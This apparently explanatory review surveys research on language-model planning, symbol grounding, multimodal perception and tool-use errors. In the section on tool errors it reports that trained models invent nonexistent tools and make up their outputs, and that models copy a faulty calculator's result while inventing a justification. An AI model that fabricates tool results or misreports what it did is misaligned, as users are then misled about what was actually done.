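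An agent can also leave only part of the work to a planning program. In SimPlan, by Hirsch and colleagues, such a program tracks the state and lists the possible actions, and a small language model ranks them. A search algorithm follows the most promising sequence and returns to an earlier one if that sequence fails. SimPlan outperformed earlier planners that used language models, although Depots and Blocksworld remained difficult. Its language model didn't have to predict the effects of actions, which was the main weakness of language models in Hirsch and colleagues' tests.

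### Models without a planner

The newest models can solve many planning problems alone. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which was later extended to models from 2026. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. The models received the PDDL files and had one attempt per problem, without tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. In the second column, random strings replace all meaningful names.

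| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Performance improved most with reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners, and only 14 fewer when the names were random. In its chain of thought, it often recognized four of the domains despite the new names, so memory might have helped there. But it lost seven problems in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, which suggests that recognition made little difference.

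This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that language models cannot plan, or with GPT-5.4's poor results when working alone on PlanBench, where the problems are much smaller. But the tests differed. La Malfa and colleagues described the problems in ordinary language and had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference plan, whereas Corrêa and colleagues supplied formal descriptions and accepted any plan that passed VAL. A judge that relies on one reference plan may reject a valid alternative. The models may also have used different amounts of reasoning.

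Classical planners keep some advantages. They solved many of the problems in seconds on a single processor core, while the models needed far more computing power and energy. In Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet, Scorpion Maidu solved about twice as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planners are also clearly better at finding the shortest plan, which this test didn't require. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL, a user would have no guarantee that a particular plan was valid.

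### A theoretical limit on plan length

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tried to use the size of a transformer's network to calculate the longest plan the transformer can reliably produce. Guo submitted the work as a doctoral thesis to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists a related paper with the same main title, but neither its abstract nor its lay summary mentions the limit on plan length. The paper's acceptance is therefore little evidence that reviewers have examined this limit.

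According to Guo's theorem, the plan length grows no faster than

L² log d / (log s + log a)

L is the number of layers, d the network's width, s the number of possible states and a the number of actions. The denominator is the information needed to name a state and an action at each step. The numerator is an estimate of how much information the network can pass on in sequence, on the assumption that chain of thought stops being useful after a certain depth.

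For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, Guo gives a limit of 89 steps in Blocksworld with four blocks. The observed maximum was 1.4 to 1.8 steps, about 50 times lower, but Guo doesn't name a source for the observed figure in the passage that reports it. Guo attributes part of the gap to five causes, including unsuitable training data and the way text is split into tokens. Together, these would lower the limit to about 31 steps. That explains about a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale, although Guo says roughly half in the thesis.

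However, the comparison can't test the theorem. Any four-block problem can be solved in at most six moves, with up to three to put every block on the table and up to three to build the new arrangement. A limit of 89 therefore excludes none of these problems. The figure of 89 also depends on a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Without a constant, the formula gives about 1,257.

GPT-5's longest valid plan in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment is a better test. It had 1,729 steps and directed an elevator taking passengers to their floors, in a domain with up to 470 passengers. If there were 400 passengers, each either waiting, on board or delivered, the problem would have at least 3⁴⁰⁰ states. With the constant that yields 89 steps for four blocks, the formula allows the same network fewer than two steps for this problem. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but the formula would require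 more than a thousand layers for a plan of 1,729 steps.

One success doesn't prove reliability, which Guo defines as success at least two times in three. But GPT-5 solved 35 of the 45 elevator problems. Unless GPT-5's architecture is very unusual, either the formula or its assumption about chain of thought is wrong for this kind of planning. Guo calls the limit a "qualitative rather than quantitative predictor", but even that seems to overstate how well it predicts.

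The thesis also reports that twelve fairly small or older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B, fell below 50% accuracy on three kinds of step-by-step task after 19 to 31 steps. The conference paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports the same range. On a test of exact state tracking, it found accuracies of 76–94% with tools and 17–42% with chain of thought alone. These results are good evidence for giving such work to a tool, but they don't establish a fixed limit for all transformers, since newer models have produced valid plans of more than 200 steps.

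### Proofs and programs

Having a model propose answers and a checker test them is useful for much more than planning. If a model finds a correct answer in 1% of independent attempts and a sound checker examines each one, 500 attempts will include an accepted answer more than 99% of the time. The system can be reliable even if the model is wrong in almost every attempt, provided that checking takes little compute and the model's chance of success isn't zero.

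Kambhampati and colleagues cited two Google DeepMind systems as existing examples. FunSearch pairs a language model with a program that evaluates its proposals, and AlphaGeometry pairs one with a symbolic reasoning program for geometry.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, makes this possible for proofs in general. A proof in Lean is code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. This matters because Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem.

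AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice. Anyone can confirm the result with algebra, without knowing how the models arrived at it.

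### Tasks without a sound checker

The advantage shrinks quickly if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose again that 1% of a model's answers are correct, and that a checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the proportion of correct ones stays the same.

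For many tasks, the only automatic checker is another language model. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 meeting plans three times, and the success rate varied by 12 percentage points. They warned that a judge may not recognize a correct solution if it can't solve the problem itself. Their judge at least had a reference answer, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

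An essay or a wedding plan has no formal standard of correctness. For such tasks, Kambhampati and colleagues would let language models comment on style as soft critics, without guarantees. Many other tasks can be partly checked. A program can verify that a trip stays within its budget, but the traveller has to judge whether it is worth taking. Software tests check only the cases that someone thought to include, so an agent's code can pass all of them and still fail on an unusual input.

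## Meaning and perception

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means the same as the problem a person had in mind. Verifying this requires knowing what the words refer to, and several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a model trained only on text cannot know this. Whether cameras and tools would help depends on what such a model lacks according to each argument.

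### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, never to the things they refer to. Harnad thought that symbolic AI programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules, are in the same position because their symbols mean something to the people who read them but nothing to the programs. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. It grew out of Searle's Chinese room, but unlike Searle, Harnad hoped to solve it.

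Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that a language model seems to face the same difficulty, although it computes with lists of numbers instead of symbols. The numbers for "dog" reflect how the word occurs alongside other words, not any contact with dogs.

In Harnad's solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarizes, a system first forms *iconic* representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. It reduces these to *categorical* representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another. The categorical representations give meaning to a basic set of words, and the system can build the rest by combining those words. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then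 identify a zebra without having seen one.

The argument is therefore that language-only models lack a link between words and the senses. A multimodal model has roughly the link Harnad described, because its image encoder extracts features that distinguish kinds of objects, and training connects those features to words. Only the basic words need this link, so the model could still learn most of its vocabulary from text.

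Harnad also has a stricter standard. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, T2 and T3. To pass T2, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with words. To pass T3, it must also match what a person can do with objects in the world, and its words must be grounded in those abilities. A chatbot with a camera doesn't pass T3, and adding a search engine or a code interpreter brings it no closer.

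### The octopus test

In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and doesn't know that the word "coconut" refers to one.

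Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The thought experiment was therefore a poor guide to how language models perform. The remaining claim is that the octopus means nothing by its messages, however good they are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. Learning it requires some way to guess at these intentions and test the guesses. The octopus in their thought experiment can't see the islands, and it can't test anything while it is only listening.

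An agent is in a better position because it can look at a photograph of the beach, ask which rope the user means, and learn from the answer that it guessed wrong. If the octopus had a camera on the island and could ask questions, Bender and Koller's argument, as stated, would no longer apply to it. One could still doubt that the octopus guesses at intentions at all, but lack of input would no longer be the reason.

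### What language leaves out

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun attributed the limits of language-only models to language itself. Any representation leaves information out, and language leaves out a great deal, including irregular shapes, the motion of objects, the brushwork of a painting, and the movements needed to surf a wave. People still understand one another because they already share a nonlinguistic understanding of the world. Browning and LeCun concluded that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system close to human intelligence.

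Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that language models could remember roughly a paragraph, far less than current models can. They also noted that a model could explain long division without being able to do it, but an agent can do the division by running one line of Python.

Browning and LeCun's main premise is explicitly about training on language alone, so it doesn't apply to a model trained on images and video as well. They listed images, recordings, graphs and maps among the formats that can express what language can't. Training on these formats answers the part of their argument about shapes and brushwork. It doesn't fully answer the part about surfing, because they thought that people gain deep understanding by exploring and experimenting as well as by watching. An agent needs to act on physical things to learn that way, and most current agents' tools act only on files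 and websites.

People can learn concepts connected with a sense they have never had. Research has found that people born blind represent colours in much the same way as sighted people do. But blind people have other senses and a body, so this doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

### Language and thought in the brain

Browning and LeCun relied on the idea that thought doesn't depend on language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews the neuroscience evidence, which is the best support for this idea.

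After brain damage, some people lose most of their ability to use words and grammar (a condition called aphasia) but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond to spoken, written and signed language are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic problems and reading computer code, which rely on other areas. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have varying degrees of intellectual disability, but their language appears close to typical.

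These findings are about the human brain. They don't show that a model trained on text has only the part that handles language, or that it can't think. The text that a model learns to continue includes worked sums, proofs and programs, which people understand with brain areas outside the language network. To predict such text well, a model must do some of what those areas do or get the same results another way. Fedorenko and colleagues also describe language as a powerful means of passing on knowledge, which is a reason to expect that a model can learn a lot from it.

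This argument doesn't depend on a model lacking a camera or a code interpreter, so adding them doesn't answer it. The warning against treating fluent language as evidence of good reasoning still applies to agents, because an agent can write an articulate explanation of a plan that doesn't work.

Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, disputes this separation of language and thought. He argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. But his case draws on aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory, and the patients with aphasia are hard to explain if thinking requires language. The cognitive scientist Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, takes a middle position. He regards language as a singular tool for human thinking, but would combine it with Bayesian models, which revise beliefs as evidence comes in, and with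 probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain situations in code. An agent with a code interpreter can at least write and run such programs.

### Grounding without sensors

Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that a model can be grounded without a camera or a body. They began by separating five things that people call grounding:

- *Referential* grounding connects a representation to a thing in the world, as "Paris" is connected to the city.
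- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- *Relational* grounding connects a word to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- *Communicative* grounding is the process by which speakers make sure that they understand each other.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects a word to entries in a store of knowledge, such as a database.

Only referential grounding solves the problem Harnad illustrated with a dictionary that defines words only by other words. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, and the second still needs a connection to the world. This is also true of Harnad's own solution, because an image inside the system is a representation too.

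They illustrated this with an imaginary brain implant, the *sensorigraph*, which records everything a person senses and does. A network trained on recordings of millions of lives could predict what someone would see, hear or do next. It would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. Yet like a language model, it would have learned to continue sequences that people produced, without interacting with the world. If language models lack meaning because they only predict sequences, this network lacks it too, and training it on more camera data would not change that.

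According to most philosophical theories of representation, a combination of cause and function connects a representation to the world. The representation has to carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. It also needs a function that it can perform well or badly, because otherwise it could never be wrong about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière thought that some language models meet both conditions. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so it carries second-hand information about the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A later stage of training, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, gives a model the function of making true statements, because people rank its answers partly by whether they are true. The model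 fails at that function when it makes a false statement.

The second condition is the weak point. The people who rank the answers can only reward what seems true to them, so one could equally say that the model's function is to produce answers they like. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model can have the function of making true statements even if it often fails to do so, but this doesn't establish which function the training gave it.

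Training with tools strengthens their case. When developers reward a model for writing code that passes its tests, or for operating a computer successfully, the model's success depends much less on anyone's opinion of its answer. If their view of what grounding requires is right, tools may contribute more to grounding than cameras do, provided the model was trained with the tools and not just given them afterwards.

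### World structure in text

If text carries information about the world, some of the world's structure should appear inside a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière collected several experiments that tested for this.

Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their red, green and blue values, and the model did well when asked for the values of other named colours. They also showed it what a few directions, such as left or north, meant in small grids made of text characters. GPT-3 could apply this to related directions and new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid. Liétard and colleagues found that language models encode the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border, though only somewhat better than chance in the weaker models.

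Li and colleagues compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They found that a linear mapping could translate the internal representations of one kind into those of the other, and that larger models matched more closely.

These results are evidence against the idea that text contains only relations among words, but they don't prove that the models refer to colours or cities. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that one can match almost any two structures given enough freedom to choose the mapping, so they base their argument on cause and function instead.

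### Comparing concepts with people's

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with and without images, a direct way to see what images add. The study used about 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated for two collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four models and ran each four times. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had learned from text and images.

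The ratings covered 18 dimensions in three groups:

- Seven were *non-sensorimotor*, such as how exciting a word is or how easily one can picture what it stands for.
- Six were *sensory*, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it.
- Five were *motor*, such as how much one experiences a flower through actions of the torso.

The models' average word ratings had a rank correlation of more than 0.5 with people's on most non-sensorimotor dimensions. Correlations were lower for the senses and for movement. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models and people ranked the words in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

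Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual people. They counted a model as matching people on a dimension unless they found evidence that it agreed with individuals less than individuals agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
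| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's results weaken the evidence from GPT-4 that learning from images helps models match people. Gemini also learned from images but matched people on none of the sensory dimensions. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in ratings that have little to do with sight, so part of its advantage over GPT-3.5 probably came from differences other than training on images.

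Xu and colleagues found better evidence that the images helped. Across both companies' models, the ones trained on images were closer to people, particularly on dimensions related to vision. They were also closer on touch, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel.

Another analysis treated each word's ratings as a position in space and compared which words lie close together for models and for people. "Pasta" and "roses" both have a strong smell, for example, but people put "pasta" closer to "noodles" because the two look and taste similar. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor dimensions, and about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report a steady decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features,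 which fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

A later experiment makes the ratings harder to interpret. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight had almost no correlation with people's own ratings (−0.08), so its image input evidently hadn't helped with this task.

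The researchers then trained the model further on people's ratings of other words, without any pictures. The similarity between how the model and people arranged words overall rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the similarity for English words to 0.577, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. But when the researchers trained it in a question-and-answer format instead, it didn't improve on five of 11 dimensions.

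Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had reorganized the model's representations. But the model may mainly have learned how people use a rating scale, which would explain why the format mattered so much. Either way, training on text alone closed most of a gap that people had attributed to a lack of experience. A model's ratings can show whether it has learned what people report about their senses, but they are weak evidence for or against grounding.

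### The caption bottleneck

A model may learn general facts about the world from text, but it often can't learn facts about a particular scene that way. For example, an agent that has to find the chipped mug on a shelf needs information about that shelf. If a separate program first turns the picture into a caption, the agent can get only the information from the picture that the caption keeps.

The limit comes from a theorem of information theory called the *data-processing inequality*. Let X be the scene, C the caption and A the model's answer. If A depends on X only through C, then

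I(X; A) ≤ I(X; C)

Here I(X; A) is the *mutual information* between the scene and the answer. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that processing the caption can't add information about the scene.

Suppose one of four mugs is chipped, and each is equally likely to be the one. Identifying it takes two bits of information. The caption "four mugs on a wooden shelf" is the same in all four cases, so it provides none of this information, and a model that sees only the caption will be right 25% of the time. If the caption adds that the damage is on the left side of the shelf, it provides one bit, and the best possible score is 50%. Neither a longer chain of thought nor a code interpreter that works only on the caption can improve on these scores.

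The inequality still allows the model to use information it already has. If people nearly always chip the mug nearest the sink, the model could guess that one and often be right, but it would give the same answer whichever mug was chipped in the picture.

An agent can escape the limit by looking again. It could ask the captioning program whether the chipped mug is in the left half and then whether it is the outer one of that pair. The two answers supply the missing two bits. The inequality no longer limits the agent to the first caption, because its answer now also depends on the scene through the replies. But the agent has to ask the right questions, which is easy when the user wants to know which mug is damaged. If the user only asks whether the shelf is ready for guests, the agent may never ask about chips. Looking again also fails if the agent ignores the replies.

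The same reasoning applies to a multimodal model with its own encoder. If the software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 1,000, a chip in the mug that was eight pixels wide becomes two, and the encoder may lose it. An agent with an image tool can crop the original photograph to the mug and view it at full resolution. If the original is blurred, cropping won't help and someone has to take another photograph. A robot could do this by moving its camera.

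The inequality also makes Browning and LeCun's argument about language more precise. A text-only model can't contain more information about the world than its training text does. But that text is enormous, and we can infer little about what billions of sentences convey together from a limit on what one sentence conveys. The experiments with colours and directions suggest that the text contains a good deal of information about things people wouldn't expect to learn from a book.

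### Mistakes in seeing

Multimodal models can misread the pictures they are given. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues showed leading models simple drawings and asked, for example, whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models often answered incorrectly, although they could describe complicated photographs fluently. A model cannot infer the answers to such questions from general knowledge, whereas someone who knows that a photograph shows a kitchen can guess much of what is in it.

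More recent tests combine vision with tool use. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) contains 828 tasks with images, videos or both, in settings that include driving, sport, surveillance and web browsing. An agent has 14 tools, and the question doesn't specify which to use. In one task, the agent has to work out which store a video comes from and what a person's clothing would normally signify. The reference solution is to describe the scene and part of the image, read the visible text and search the web.

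All ten models tested, including GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, scored below 50% on *full-chain success*, which depends on the intermediate steps as well as the result. Tasks took three steps on average. If each step had the same independent chance of success, a 79% chance per step would give a score of 49%, so the models may have done most steps correctly.

The score also doesn't show how many failures were perception errors. Ashraf and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent can't answer from the picture alone, so a model with perfect vision could still fail by choosing the wrong tool. Several of the tools describe images in words, which reintroduces the caption bottleneck even for a model that can see the image itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are no guide to how well models released in 2026 can see. The scores do show that image input and a set of visual tools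 weren't enough to make those agents reliable.

### Acting in the world, and LeCun's case for world models

Embodied systems such as Google's PaLM-E control robots as well as producing words. Gato, a 2022 model from DeepMind, is a single network trained on text, images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention it as a small real counterpart to their imaginary network trained on recorded lives. They think having a body isn't enough for grounding, since a robot could learn only to continue recorded sequences. Harnad's stricter test, by contrast, requires a robot whose physical abilities match a person's.

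LeCun thinks the problem lies in how these systems learn. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence will need a new approach (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By then the leading language models accepted images and used tools, so he evidently doesn't think those additions are enough.

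LeCun's alternative is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will change, in particular after an action. Suppose a robot has to clear a table. It predicts that a mug will fall off the edge if pushed to the left, so it rejects that action. It predicts a better result from lifting the mug, so it does that instead. The PDDL files that classical planners use also describe the effects of actions, but a person or a language model has to write them. LeCun wants the system to learn these effects from video and other sensory data.

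LeCun's design predicts an abstract description of the next situation rather than every detail. If a mug falls and breaks, the description might include that the mug is broken and leave out the positions of the pieces. Nobody can predict exactly where each piece will land, so training a network to do so wastes effort.

LeCun has a stake in this dispute. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he wrote the 2022 essay, and according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company that works on world models. This doesn't count against his argument, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other people.

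The planning experiments give LeCun's critics some support. To produce its long elevator plans, GPT-5 had to get the effects of every action right or find a pattern that made tracking them unnecessary. A language model can therefore handle the consequences of actions well when someone has written down all the rules. LeCun's case is stronger for tasks whose rules nobody can write down, such as a robot folding a wet towel or picking up an unfamiliar object. There, a code interpreter has no rules to run, and the agent has to learn what its actions do by watching or trying.

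## Errors in choosing, using and trusting tools

Even when a code interpreter or a planner can do the hard part of a task, the model still has to do the work around it. This work consists of five jobs:

- *Seeing that a tool is needed.* A user asks for today's exchange rate, and the model gives a rate from its training data.
- *Choosing the tool.* The model searches the web for the product of two long numbers when it could have run a line of code.
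- *Stating the task correctly.* The user wants a table for next Friday, and the model asks the booking program for this Friday.
- *Noticing a wrong output.* A weather service reports 45°C in Vienna in January, and the model recommends light clothing.
- *Using a right output.* The model finds a page that gives a shop's closing time as five o'clock, and tells the user six.

The earlier chain of probabilities covered only stating the task and reading the result.

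A failure at any of these jobs can have several causes. The model may have the same weakness when it works with text alone. Combining the model with the tool may cause the failure, in which case the model would have done better without the tool. Or the model may have learned a bad habit in training that different training could remove.

### Calling tools that don't exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models decline a request when they lack the right tool. They collected questions that each required one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. When asked for the current time in a village, for example, a model might invent a function for looking up the time and make up its output.

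They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. The first two columns of figures show how often, in per cent, each version invented or misused a tool, and the last column shows its score on ordinary tool tasks.

| Version of the model | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available | Score on tool tasks |
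|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| The same, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| The same, trained further to admit that a tool is missing | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training on school mathematics alone, without tools, also raised the rate of invented tool calls. Yin and colleagues concluded that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version trained with written reasoning also improved much more on the tool tasks, so it may have invented more calls simply because it had learned to call tools more readily.

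Qwen3-8B, a newer model whose reasoning can be switched on and off, rarely invented a tool when it had none. It did so for 4.1% of 296 questions with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four questions that could be chance. The difference was clearer when an irrelevant tool was available, with rates of 36.2% and 56.8%.

These results mostly point to a training fault. Yin and colleagues say that fixing it unavoidably makes the model less useful, but they tried only two remedies on one small model. Language-only models show much the same weakness when they make up today's weather. An agent's harness can return an error message when the model calls a nonexistent tool, but that doesn't help if the model also writes the tool's output itself and carries on.

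### Trusting a wrong output

A tool can also return a wrong result without an error message. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five then-current models 300 short arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. Each output had a wrong digit, the wrong number of digits or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator, so this failure comes from combining the model with the faulty tool.

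Simply warning the weaker models that the tool could be wrong removed much of the problem. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. Gemini 1.5 was already at 93% and rose to 95%.

The larger models could also reject most wrong results on problems they couldn't solve themselves. This is possible because checking a result can be much easier than calculating it. In the long multiplication above, the digits of the first number add up to 54, a multiple of nine, so the digits of the product must also add up to a multiple of nine. They add up to 99. If the calculator had gotten a single digit wrong, the sum would not have been a multiple of nine, unless the error was a 0 in place of a 9 or a 9 in place of a 0.

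However, all five models became much worse at rejecting wrong results when the correct answer was above a million. In this case the model's own weakness carries over to the system, because a model that is poor with large numbers is also poor at spotting wrong ones.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested newer models on longer tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. Six models attempted 24 tasks under several conditions, in 1,920 trials overall. In most conditions, the software made one tool call go wrong. When the tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planned fault, partly because the simulated services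 sometimes produced their own errors.

Kraishan also asked two of the models to check every result, but this made no difference. The contrast with the broken calculator probably comes from what the models could check. A model can redo a short sum, but it can't tell that a share price is wrong unless it has another source or calls the tool again. A person in the same position would also miss many of these errors. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats such failures as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool rather than of any one part.

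More reasoning didn't help either. Reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often.

An agent can also notice a wrong output and still fail. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied six open multimodal models that can crop and enlarge part of a picture. In one experiment, they replaced every requested crop with a random part of the same picture. The accuracy of one model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% on V\*, a test about small details in large pictures. Without the cropping tool, it scored 82.3%.

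The most affected models often wrote that the crop didn't match their request, but then requested it again. Mini-o3 used up all its permitted calls in 84.8% of runs, though it could usually have answered from the original picture, which it still had. Wang and colleagues also tried forcing the models to answer at the limit, but this recovered only part of the loss. Combining the model with the tool created this failure, though training a model to give up on a faulty tool might remove it.

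### Using a right output

The same random crops made almost no difference to two of the other models, DeepEyes and Thyme. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V\* with the real crops and 83.8% with the random ones. It also scored 83.3% without the tool, so the crops evidently weren't helping it.

To examine single calls, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured the right answer after the real crop, and compared this with a random crop at the same point. They then sorted each run on V\* into one of four groups (per cent of runs):

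| Model | Crops helped, and the model stopped in time | Crops helped, but the model kept calling | Crops made little or no difference | No calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 45.0 | 9.9 | 34.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9 | 3.1 | 70.7 | 5.2 |
| DeepEyes | 7.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 19.4 |

The high figures for crops that made little difference are less worrying than they look, because they include runs in which the model already strongly favoured the right answer before its first call. Such runs were the main reason for Qwen3-VL-8B's 70.7%. Their calls waste tokens but are not mistakes.

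Wang and colleagues also found that most of the tool's benefit came from runs in which crops helped and the model stopped in time. This is partly true by definition, because a run is included in this group only if at least one crop moved the model towards the right answer. The random-crop experiment is better evidence that some models ignore the crops they receive.

Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer. A model gets the same reward whether or not a crop helped, so nothing discourages useless calls. They haven't tested this by training models with different rewards. If they are right, this is another training fault rather than a limit on what the models can see.

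Models also differ in how well they use the same output. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (Ansell and Toney-Wails, 2026), six players competed in a text version of the board game Clue. Three were copies of GPT-4o-mini and three were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, both fairly small models. Players must work out which three of 21 cards are hidden, using the cards others show them and the times when nobody can show one.

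In six games, the players relied on the written history, and none named all three cards. In another six, a program kept a table for each player showing who could still hold each card, and the harness put it into the prompt every turn. In these games, 34 of the 36 players named all three.

When they worked in text alone, these models were therefore limited in how well they could track many small facts over a long game, and the outside record largely removed that limit. The program also did much of the deduction, and it output the solution once only one combination was left.

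The prompt told the players to treat the table as authoritative. Wrong deductions per player in each game fell from 2.39 to 0.11 for Gemini, but only from 2.39 to 1.67 for GPT-4o-mini. Players also continued to collect information after the table had given them the solution. On average, the game-ending accusation came 8 turns later for Gemini players and 11 turns later for GPT-4o-mini players, although every player gets a chance to accuse within six turns. Ansell and Toney-Wails hadn't told the players to accuse as soon as they knew the solution, so a better prompt might fix the delay.

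### Right answers with weaker reasoning

A tool can improve a model's answers and still make its explanations worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, collected 1,679 competition problems in mathematics for which Python is useful but not enough. They used 1,000 of them to test seven models with and without a code interpreter. Where the final answers were correct, GPT-5 judged which of a model's two solutions had fewer errors in reasoning. All figures are percentages:

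| Model | Correct without interpreter | Correct with interpreter | Judge preferred the solution with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
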